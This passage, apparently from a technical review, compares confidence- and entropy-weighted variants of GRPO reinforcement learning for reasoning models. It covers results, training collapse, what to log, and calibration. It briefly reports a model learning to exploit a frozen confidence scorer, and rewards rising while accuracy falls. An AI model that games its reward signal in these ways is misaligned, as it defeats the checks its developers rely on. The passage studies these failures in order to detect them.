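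The tests of α support the same conclusion. Average accuracy was 52.7% at α = 0.01, 56.6% at 0.02 and 54.6% at 0.03. No question's weight differs by more than 0.01 between neighbouring settings, so the 3.9-point jump looks like ordinary variation between runs. None of these settings changes the weights enough to test whether giving less weight to questions with scattered answers helps.

### Scattered answers as the most useful ones

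The opposite view is that models learn most from questions with scattered answers, because GRPO gives a training signal only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table shows the sum of the absolute GRPO advantages in a group of eight answers.

| Final answers | Correct rollouts | Normalised semantic entropy | Total size of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 8 | 0 | 0 |
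| 4–2–2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 4–2–2 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 4–2–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all different | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |

A group never produces an update when its rollouts all agree, and it may not produce one even when they disagree. In Chen and colleagues' illustration of an uncertain question, six rollouts give six different wrong answers. Because all six are wrong, every advantage is 0, and shrinking the advantages has no effect.

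Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, develop this objection in terms of gradient variance, which is how much the updates from different rollouts to the same question disagree. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each rollout has a gradient, the change to the model that would make that rollout more likely. The variance of these gradients is the average variance within clusters plus the variance between the clusters' average gradients.
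2. Semantic entropy depends only on the clusters' shares, so it contains no information about the variance within them.
3. The variance between clusters is roughly half the sum, over all pairs of clusters, of share × share × squared distance between their gradients. Semantic entropy reflects the shares but not the distances, so a small arithmetic slip counts the same as a completely different method.
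4. The actual update multiplies each gradient by an advantage, which depends on the rewards. Semantic entropy doesn't use the rewards, so shrinking updates on scattered questions can remove the ones with the most to teach.

They call the problem in steps 2 and 3 the anisotropic gap and the one in step 4 the calibration gap. The last step is the more convincing objection to SEED-GRPO. High gradient variance can reflect noise or useful contrast, so a better estimate of the variance isn't enough to decide whether to shrink the update.

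### GCPO

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is GCPO (Geometric-aware Calibrated Policy Optimization), which multiplies each advantage by two weights:

- geometry weight = 1 − a × (spread of the answers)²
- reward weight = 1 + a × (spread of the rewards ÷ largest possible spread)

The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One version, cosine dispersion, measures the average distance between pairs of answers. The other, barycentric transport, measures how far each cluster is from a shared average direction. The constant a is a chosen strength divided by ln G, and a strength of 0.6 worked well.

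At that strength, a half-correct group of eight answers has a reward weight of 1.29. If the answers are unrelated, with embeddings at right angles to one another, the geometry weight is 0.78 with cosine dispersion but 0.97 with barycentric transport. Nearly all the reweighting with barycentric transport therefore comes from the rewards, and GCPO mostly increases updates where SEED-GRPO would slightly reduce them.

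The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three question-answering datasets:

| | NarrativeQA, accuracy | Qasper, accuracy | HotpotQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.2 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with semantic entropy | 71.8 | 13.3 | 57.3 |
| GCPO, cosine dispersion | 72.6 | 13.7 | 60.0 |
| GCPO, barycentric transport | 73.8 | 13.9 | 60.8 |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. GCPO did best, but semantic entropy alone achieved about 70% of the improvement on each dataset. This seems to conflict with the paper's title and suggests that the benefit doesn't depend much on closing the two gaps. Using the reward weight alone remained competitive but did worse than either full version, which is surprising for barycentric transport because its geometry weight changes so little.

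The mathematics results are weaker. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GCPO with cosine dispersion scored 74.7% on MATH-500 and 38.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 68.5% and 36.3% for semantic entropy. But Chen and colleagues list 74.2% and 37.6% for Dr. GRPO, which uses the same base model and no uncertainty weighting. This comparison shows little sign of a gain from uncertainty weighting, though it isn't controlled because the training setups differ.

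Zhang and colleagues also checked how well each measure tracks gradient variance. On MATH problems, the correlation was 0.41 for semantic entropy, 0.58 for cosine dispersion and 0.61 for barycentric transport. On OlympiadBench, all three correlations were between 0.14 and 0.17, with semantic entropy's slightly higher than the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two mathematical solutions can be almost identical until a single mistake, while two valid ones can look very different.

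### Skipping uniform groups or sampling them differently

SEED-GRPO and GCPO only rescale advantages, so they get no training signal from uniform groups, which can make up most of the data. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that uniform groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch in two training setups. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a GRPO run on MATH in which 59% of recorded steps had no spread in reward. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late.

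Le and colleagues measured how much extra sampling DAPO's filter needs on hard data. Their 8-billion-parameter model at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so the filter needed about 50 times as many samples to fill one. Over the same 1,056 updates, training with the filter took 5.3 times as many rollouts as GRPO, and average accuracy was no better (49.6%, against 49.9% for GRPO). With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and easier questions, the filter took 2.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 32.9%. GRESO, which uses a question's history to predict which groups will have only one outcome and skips them before sampling, needed fewer rollouts than DAPO's filter but scored slightly lower on both models.

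Another option is to make the rollouts more varied. ERPO, the method in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), does this by raising the sampling temperature on questions that no longer give a training signal. The rollouts may then include both right and wrong answers, and correctness still determines the update. However, the model might not make an error in normal use if that error appears only at a high temperature.

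### RL-ZVP: a fixed direction with uncertain sizes

Le and colleagues' own method, RL-ZVP (Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Variance Prompts), leaves mixed groups to GRPO and gives tokens in uniform groups these advantages:

- all correct: α × token entropy
- all wrong: −α × (highest token entropy in the answer − token entropy)

Every correct answer gets reinforcement, most of it on uncertain tokens. Every wrong answer gets a penalty, most of it on certain tokens, so that the model can still explore at its decision points. With α = 0.1, the setting Le and colleagues recommend, the advantages in an answer whose most uncertain token has an entropy of 4 are as follows:

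| Token entropy | Group all correct | Group all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.005 | −0.395 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| 4 | +0.40 | 0 |

The two formulas differ in strength. If the average entropy in this answer is 0.5, the average advantage is +0.05 in an all-correct group and −0.35 in an all-wrong one, which is seven times as large in magnitude. Tokens the model is nearly certain of have small gradients, which offsets some of the imbalance. A single very uncertain token still raises the penalty on the whole answer.

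RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, using the same number of rollouts as GRPO. It also beat the filtering methods when they had the same number of updates and several times as many rollouts. Average pass@8 rose by about 4 to 5 points.

The ablations used the smaller model and three of the benchmarks:

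| Variant | Average accuracy | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8 | 66.4 |
| RL-ZVP | 49.9 | 69.8 |
| Signal from all-correct groups only | 47.8 | 66.3 |
| Signal from all-wrong groups only | 47.3 | 66.7 |
| +1 or −1 for every token, no entropy | 46.9 | 66.1 |

Le and colleagues conclude from the last row that scaling by entropy is essential. But an advantage of 1 is also several times larger than almost any that RL-ZVP gives. In their tests, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 45.8%, below GRPO, which shows that size matters. A run with small constant advantages, such as +0.05 and −0.35, would separate the effect of entropy from that of size.

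RL-ZVP produced much smaller gains in an outside test. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a version of GRPO that replays earlier questions, and trained Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Average scores on text, image and video benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The models and tasks differ from Le and colleagues', and the replay buffer may already recover some of what is lost to uniform groups. As an alternative to relying on entropy, *Beyond Entropy* (2026) proposes Contrastive Policy Optimization, which accounts for correctness when it adjusts advantages.

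### EP-GRPO: what training has already changed

Yu and colleagues' EP-GRPO uses a different signal, the change in each token's log-probability relative to a fixed reference model. It multiplies this change by +1 in correct answers and −1 in wrong ones. It then divides each answer into ten stretches with equal shares of the answer's total entropy, and standardises the values within each stretch across the group. Finally, it adds 0.2 times the result to the usual advantage. When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, the usual advantage is zero, so the added term is the only correctness-related signal.

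The standardising step undermines the intended direction. Subtracting the mean makes some values positive and some negative, whatever sign they had before. Take three tokens in the same stretch whose log-probabilities have changed by +0.3, 0 and −0.3:

| Change in log-probability | Group all correct | Group all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

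In an all-correct group, EP-GRPO strengthens whatever training has already made more likely and weakens the rest. In an all-wrong group, it reverses earlier changes and reinforces some tokens in wrong answers. Standardising also enlarges tiny differences, as it does with small reward bonuses. This matters most early in training, when the model still differs little from the reference.

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps with eight rollouts per question. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 22.9% accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks with EP-GRPO and 18.1% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with EP-GRPO and 27.1% with GRPO. Raising GRPO's group size to ten brought the smaller model to only 19.1%. EP-GRPO also changes the token advantages in mixed groups, so these gains don't isolate the effect of using uniform groups. All the runs used one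 random seed.

The pass@k results for these models add almost nothing to their average accuracies. The 3-billion-parameter GRPO model averaged 4.58% on the 2024 AIME. If every problem were equally hard, its pass@16 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0458)¹⁶, or 52.8%, and the reported figure is 53.4%. The other pass@k figures for the trained models fit the same formula to within about 0.6 points. They therefore seem to have been calculated from overall accuracy instead of problem by problem, so they can't show whether EP-GRPO solves a wider range of problems.

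### ICPO and Miner

ICPO ranks the rollouts by confidence in a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and GRPO then standardises the scores, which produces full-sized advantages. In the earlier example, the mean token probabilities were 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If all four answers are correct, the advantages are +1.42, +0.19, −0.23 and −1.38, so the model becomes less likely to repeat the correct answer it was most confident in. If all four are wrong but properly formatted, ICPO's cap makes the first three scores equal. The advantages are then +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, so ICPO penalises the most confident error but reinforces the other three.

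Wang, Li and colleagues tested ICPO on questions whose rollouts all had the same outcome. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.5% with ICPO and 56.2% with GRPO. GRPO gets no correctness signal from these uniform groups, so the result is closer to a comparison of training with no training than of two training methods. In their main experiments, which included mixed groups, the two methods scored almost the same on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B. A run with random scores in place of confidence would show how much of the 12-point gap depends on confidence.

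*Miner* (2026) uses only all-correct groups, so it doesn't address the harder case of all-wrong groups. It turns the model's uncertainty into a reward and gives more credit to uncertain tokens. Its largest gains over GRPO were 4.58 points in pass@1 and 6.66 points in pass@k.

### Why all-wrong groups are riskier

A uniform group still contains some information about correctness. A model that solves a question 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups of eight. Reinforcing those answers takes probability away from the wrong ones it would sometimes give. If the model always solves the question, the update only shifts probability from correct answers it didn't sample to those it did. The main danger in an all-correct group is therefore lost variety. ICPO and Miner reduce that danger by favouring uncertainty, while EP-GRPO may add to it.

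When every rollout in a group is wrong, the checker identifies answers to avoid but provides no correct answer to reinforce. Penalising one wrong answer shifts probability to other answers, mostly those that were already likely, which may also be wrong. If the uncertainty signal ranks the rollouts and gives some of them positive advantages, it directly reinforces errors.

Penalizing every step of a wrong answer also punishes much more sound reasoning than rewarding every step of a correct answer reinforces bad reasoning. Yu and colleagues sampled answers to 500 MATH problems and had a language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 6.6% of the steps in correct answers to be wrong and 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be right. RL-ZVP penalizes uncertain tokens less, which helps only if those tokens are the sound ones, and their entropy doesn't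 show whether they are.

Confidence may become misleading in these groups. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at important decision tokens and found that it fell faster in wrong rollouts than in right ones. By the end of training, the model was more confident at those tokens when it was wrong. Rewarding confidence in all-wrong groups would then strengthen the errors that are hardest to undo. LENS, another method that *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* tests, instead increases the penalty on a wrong answer as the model's confidence in it rises.

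All-wrong groups are still useful despite the greater risk. In Le and colleagues' ablation, they contributed about as much as all-correct groups. Chen, Zheng and colleagues got their best results at large k by updating only on questions with no correct rollout. A model has the most to gain from these questions, and a penalty that never turns positive is a safer way to use them than a ranking.

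## Detecting when the confidence signal takes over training

When every rollout in a group is wrong, the correctness rewards are all equal, so a method that ranks the rollouts by confidence is training on confidence alone. Some researchers have trained models entirely on confidence, with no checker, and their runs show what the signal does without a correctness reward to counteract it.

Two early methods, Intuitor and RENT, reward confidence instead of correctness. Intuitor uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO, and Zhao and colleagues report that it matches GRPO with a correctness reward on mathematics benchmarks and transfers better to programming. RENT rewards low token entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a reward for correct formatting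 alone reached 13.9%. On GSM8K, the formatting reward did slightly better than RENT (91.1% against 90.0%). Except on GSM8K, they trained on the test questions without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. They also warn that RENT can fail catastrophically when a model is confidently wrong.

### Why training on confidence sharpens a model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the failures as sharpening: the training strengthens whatever the model already preferred. They start with majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to rollouts with the group's most common final answer and 0 to the rest. Let p be the model's probability of giving that answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If one update reached its optimum, the result would be

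new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by e^(1/β). Real updates make only part of this change, but if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes progress, p approaches 1. The model keeps its original solutions that lead to the majority answer, in their original proportions, and loses all the others, even if that answer is wrong.

He et al. tracked the majority answer's share of rollouts on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using mean log-probability as the reward. The answer it gave when always choosing the most likely token changed between right and wrong on only three problems.

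The full proof covers only majority voting. Most token-based scores have only a proof sketch, and self-certainty needs a separate argument because it ignores which token the model sampled. The proof also measures the penalty relative to the latest model, so the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. A penalty measured from a fixed reference model would limit the total change in the odds to a factor of e^(1/β). At the tested value of β = 0.005, that limit is e^200, which is too large to matter in practice. This may be why the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

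### Which formula leads to which failure

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems from DAPO with five different rewards. Training with the majority-voting reward at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
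|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | agreement on the final answer | gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | distributions far from uniform, averaged over tokens | gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | likely tokens, and fewer of them | answers shrank |
| Mean log-probability | likely tokens, on average | repetition |
| Negative token entropy | predictable positions, on average | repetition |

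The last three failures follow from the length effects described earlier. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favors short answers. With a mean log-probability of −0.10 per token, cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 multiplies its probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Rewarding the average log-probability per token instead favors predictable padding, which a model can produce by repeating itself.

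Majority voting uses only the final answers, so neither trick helps. Self-certainty's slower decline is harder to explain. He et al. consider it a less aggressive target than probability, but it is also averaged over tokens, and its formula does not rule out padding.

The settings affected when training failed. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with 8 lasted a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

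Training stayed stable for 600 steps on 128 questions or fewer, but collapsed on 512 or more. In one test with 32 questions, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, yet scores on other problems still improved. He et al. suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing much elsewhere, which fits with the model moving about half as far from its starting point with 32 questions as with 512.

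### Confidence rewards for programming

Jin and colleagues tested four confidence rewards on code: self-certainty, token entropy, mean log-probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples and trained it on 6,753 programming problems, with 16 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens per problem. The comparison run used GRPO with real test results as the reward.

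| | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy along the sampled answer | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, peaked early in training. With token entropy as the training signal, it reached 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100, and then declined. With self-certainty, it fell to 9.3% by step 200.

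The direction of the length change was less consistent than the table suggests. In tests that varied the number of rollouts, training with every reward except self-certainty ended with answers of 8,000 tokens or more at 16 rollouts, and with short answers at 8 or 12. But the main results show short answers at step 100, apparently also with 16 rollouts. The answers may have shrunk first and grown later, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Monitoring should therefore check for both shorter and longer answers.

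Confidence rewards did work under some conditions, such as when they were stopped early. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to GRPO at step 50 and trained for 40 more steps, accuracy reached 15.1%, close to GRPO from scratch. Switching at step 80 gave 12.5%, and at step 105, 12.0%. With token entropy instead of self-certainty, however, even the step-105 model recovered to 14.8%, so late damage is not always permanent.

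The other favourable case was Qwen3-4B, trained with a 16,000-token limit. Self-certainty reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO. The two were nearly equal on a newer version, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME problems. Jin and colleagues credit the model's greater capacity, but a 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed much as the small one did. In experiments by He and colleagues, smaller models also lasted longer before collapsing than larger ones from the same family.

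A likelier explanation is that Qwen3-4B's confidence already tracked correctness well enough on these problems. Testing this explanation also requires a random-reward control, which Jin and colleagues did not run on Qwen3-4B. On the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, random rewards did about as well as confidence rewards.

A short trial can indicate how stable a model is likely to be. He et al. train the model by rewarding answers that match the majority vote, and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this step also gained more from ordinary training with rewards from a checker. The trials used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

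### What changes when the checker stays

These collapses don't show that a method that checks answers for correctness will fail in the same way. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO stayed stable with 8, 12 and 16 rollouts, and they left combinations of confidence and correctness rewards for later work.

In a mixed group, the checker's verdict still guides training as long as the confidence term is too small to lift a wrong answer's reward above a right one's. The weight at which this fails depends on whether confidence is scored as the sum or the mean of the token log-probabilities. Suppose correct answers get 1, wrong ones get 0, and the software adds the score times a weight, with no cap. In the four-rollout example, if the score is the sum, the confident error C (−20) overtakes the unsure success B (−60) at any weight above 0.025. If the score is the mean (−0.10 for C and −0.20 for B),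 the weight would have to exceed 10.

If a method adds its confidence bonus before standardising rewards, a uniform group gets the same update as in confidence-only training, because its correctness rewards are all equal and cancel out. A bonus for confident answers could then reinforce itself. As the model becomes more confident, its rollouts agree more often, so more groups become uniform and confidence alone determines more of the training.

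Drift is limited in all-correct groups because the correctness reward affects training again as soon as one rollout is wrong. In all-wrong groups, it has no effect until the model happens to find a right answer. Filtering out both kinds of group removes this source of drift, and so does multiplying advantages by the confidence signal instead of adding the signal to rewards. Multiplication can still do harm, since SCARL lost nine points without normalisation. UCAS also had a small loss at its highest strength, but that may be noise.

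The incentives to change answer length also remain, because the checker gives all correct answers the same reward. ConfClip rewards a high mean log-probability, and its answers became shorter late in training. SCARL should instead favor longer answers, because it sums log-probabilities, which makes long answers score as less confident. It therefore reinforces long correct answers more and penalizes short wrong answers more.

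Which model computes the score also matters. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the base model, the model in training quickly learned to exploit the score. They saw no such exploitation when the model in training computed the score itself. But the collapses on code happened with that setup, so updating the scorer doesn't guarantee stability.

### How bonuses for uncertainty fail

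Rewarding a model for uncertainty can push it towards rambling or random text. Most of the evidence comes from conventional entropy bonuses. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), sample outputs became meaningless after entropy rose out of control. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes the same result from simple entropy maximisation.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain this. If a model is certain of the next token and then moves 1% of its probability to one plausible alternative, entropy rises from 0 to 0.056. If it spreads that 1% over 10,000 unsuitable tokens instead, entropy rises to 0.148, so the bonus rewards the unsuitable tokens far more. With a 1% chance of an unsuitable token at each step, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten of them. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically,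 and reports that a bonus weight of 0.05 destabilised training and could drive the model towards a uniform distribution.

No single weight on the entropy bonus seems to work throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, explains that the pressure towards low entropy changes as training proceeds. A weight that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. The right weight also depends on the data. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy bonus lost entropy on mathematics data, but with the same weight its entropy rose too much on mathematics and code. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better in both cases.

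High entropy doesn't guarantee varied reasoning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) examined a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B and found that words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were replaced by rigid templates built on "so" and "let". It links this shift to excessive entropy. Entropy spikes also don't always come from a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* reports late spikes in small models trained as agents, usually after the reward had stopped improving. In one online-shopping task, the reward then dropped abruptly.

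This evidence applies less directly to CDE and ICPO, which reward unlikely answers instead of training the model to flatten its distributions. Their main risk is reinforcing low-confidence wrong answers in groups where every answer is wrong. The closest example is ConfClip's collapse when its confidence score had no lower limit.

### Noisy and reversed correctness rewards

The checker can also be unreliable, especially when another language model does the grading. Wang and colleagues tested ICPO by raising or lowering the rewards of a random 40% of rollouts by 0.3 at each step. They report that GRPO degraded severely while ICPO kept learning, but they give the results only as curves.

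In one worked example of how ICPO can help, noise raises the reward for a confident wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the reward for an unconfident correct answer from 1.0 to 0.7.

| Advantage | Confident error | Unsure success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no noise | −0.82 | +1.22 |
| GRPO, with noise | −0.39 | +0.59 |
| ICPO, with noise | −0.66 | +0.78 |

(The paper prints −0.34 and +0.34 for GRPO with noise, but those values fit a reward of 0.6 for the success, not 0.7.)

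The example is favourable. Noise can just as easily lower the reward for a confident success or raise the reward for an error made with low confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither method gives accurate guidance in those cases.

The noise also never ranks a well-formatted wrong answer above a correct one, because the wrong answer's reward can rise to at most 0.4 and the correct one's can fall no lower than 0.7. It does more damage in uniform groups, where GRPO turns it into full-sized advantages. With five rollouts per question, about 92% of uniform groups would contain at least one altered reward. ICPO adds differences of similar size to these groups, which may reduce the noise's effect. A run that dropped uniform groups before adding the noise would show how much of ICPO's lead comes from them.

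Wang and colleagues warn that wholly wrong rewards reverse the method's effect. If the checker swapped every verdict in the four-rollout example, D (wrong and unsure) would look like a valuable rare success and get the most reinforcement. A (correct and sure) would look like a confident error and get the largest penalty. GRPO would also train in the wrong direction, but ICPO would concentrate the damage on these two answers. Confidence scores can't reveal this problem, so someone has to check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

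### What to log during training

Entropy and answer length also change under plain GRPO, so the best comparison is a plain GRPO run with the same model, data and settings. The correctness reward and the confidence term need separate logs because their total can rise while accuracy falls.

One way to measure the added signal is to compute each rollout's advantage with and without the confidence term, sum the absolute differences, and divide by the sum of the absolute correctness advantages. This ratio can hide the effect of uniform groups. In the earlier CDE example, where a tenth of the groups are uniform, it is only 0.16, even though most of the added signal comes from those groups.

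The rate of overconfident errors also needs a baseline. For groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts, the baseline is their average error rate, and the rate to compare with it is how often the most confident rollout in a group is wrong. If confidence carried no information about correctness, the two rates would be about equal.

The studies above don't establish thresholds that hold across models. The warnings and remedies below are inferences from their results.

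| What to log | Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls much faster than in the GRPO run | Weaken any preference for sure answers; loosen the upper clip |
| Entropy | Climbs while accuracy is flat or falling | Reduce or remove the uncertainty bonus; check whether the GRPO run has the same spike |
| Answer length, for right and wrong answers separately | Shrinks steadily, or more answers hit the length limit | Check whether the score favours short or long text; change the score or reduce its weight |
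| Repetition, such as the share of repeated phrases | Rises along with average confidence | Exclude looping answers from the bonus; stop rewarding token averages |
| avg@k and pass@k on held-out questions | Either falls while the total reward rises | Return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with correctness alone |
| Share of mixed groups whose surest rollout is wrong | Rises above the average error rate | Remove any reward for confidence; check a sample of verdicts by hand |
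| Ratio of added to correctness advantage, with the share from uniform groups | Grows during training, or comes mostly from uniform groups | Filter uniform groups or add the term after standardising; lower its weight over time |

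## Effects on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy

After training, a model's confidence can help people decide which answers to check, or which of several answers to use. Rewards that depend only on correctness tend to make the model's confidence less useful for these decisions, and adding a confidence signal can reduce this problem or make it worse.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence

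*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfident guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess gets an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward for a guess is also the same whether the model expresses certainty or doubt.

After training with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B was right 63% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have the same gap. Before training, the gap was larger (0.53), mainly because the model was right only 39.7% of the time. On six other datasets, where training hardly changed accuracy, the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

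Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B. Average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that the correctness reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer. But any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so their argument shows only that the reward does not prevent the model from concentrating on one answer.

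*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), compares models on factual questions. It measures accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) only on the questions that all the compared models attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
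|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, trained on worked solutions | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, trained on worked solutions | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

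The reasoning models almost stopped declining to answer. But models trained only to imitate worked solutions changed in the same way, and DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. The table therefore doesn't show that the correctness reward itself damages calibration, and Tu and colleagues say these problems aren't unique to reinforcement learning.

### Ranking and calibration

Ranking, as earlier, is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which papers call AUC or AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. It is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers.

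Training can improve one and worsen the other. The table gives the four rollouts made-up confidences and uses ten equal bands.

| | A: correct | B: correct | C: wrong | D: wrong | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Same confidence for all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

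After training, every correct answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, but the model's average confidence is 96% and only half its answers are right. In the last row, calibration is perfect, but the confidence scores don't help in choosing between answers. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because the scores can be rescaled using a set of checked answers. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking.

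On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that the average probability of the answer's tokens was slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than the confidence their method trains the model to state (0.72 against 0.69), but its calibration error was much higher (0.36 against 0.03). They explain that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer's tokens.

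### Training for better ranking

Ke and colleagues report that SCARL raised the separation in confidence between right and wrong rollouts in three runs. It rose from 0.65 to 1.06 standard deviations in the DAPO run described earlier, from 0.50 to 0.97 with GSPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 0.95 to 1.20 with GRPO on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. This measure rises if right and wrong answers move further apart in confidence, or if the confidence of answers with the same outcome becomes less spread out. SCARL is designed to reduce that spread, and a 39% reduction would account for the full rise from 0.65 to 1.06.

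Either way, the ranking on training questions probably improved. Better ranking does not imply better calibration, because a summed log-probability of −20 is not an estimate of how often the answer is right. Ke and colleagues did not test whether SCARL's confidence helps in choosing answers or declining to give them.

CAPO (Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization) trains for ranking directly. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, pair every right answer in a group with every wrong one and weight each pair:

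pair weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(gap ÷ τ))

The gap is the right answer's mean log-probability minus the wrong answer's, and τ is 0.5 or 0.6. A right answer's advantage is the sum of its pair weights, and a wrong answer's advantage is the negative of the sum of its pair weights. A pair therefore counts for little when the right answer has a much higher mean log-probability than the wrong one, and counts most when it has a much lower one. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contains no pairs, so it gets no update.

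With τ at 0.5, the four rollouts from earlier get +0.95, +1.05, −1.05 and −0.95, which match CDE's values to two decimal places. Yet in Wang, Lou and colleagues' tests, CDE and two other methods improved ranking only slightly and sometimes made it worse. One possible reason is that CDE also trains on uniform groups, where its bonus is unrelated to correctness.

The theoretical case for CAPO is that plain GRPO, with the sampled answers held fixed, is equivalent to widening the gap in every pair without limit. GRPO can therefore improve its objective by widening gaps in pairs that are already in order, which doesn't improve the ranking. Ranking did decline as training went on in the CAPO experiments with GRPO and GSPO, though the theory doesn't prove that it must.

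CAPO also ignores right answers to which the base model assigns very low probability, treating them as probable lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns very high probability, treating them as probably near-correct reasoning. Without this filter, entropy climbed and accuracy stalled. Ignoring those wrong answers is risky, though, because training may then fail to penalize the repeated errors that Yang found, which are often the base model's most common errors.

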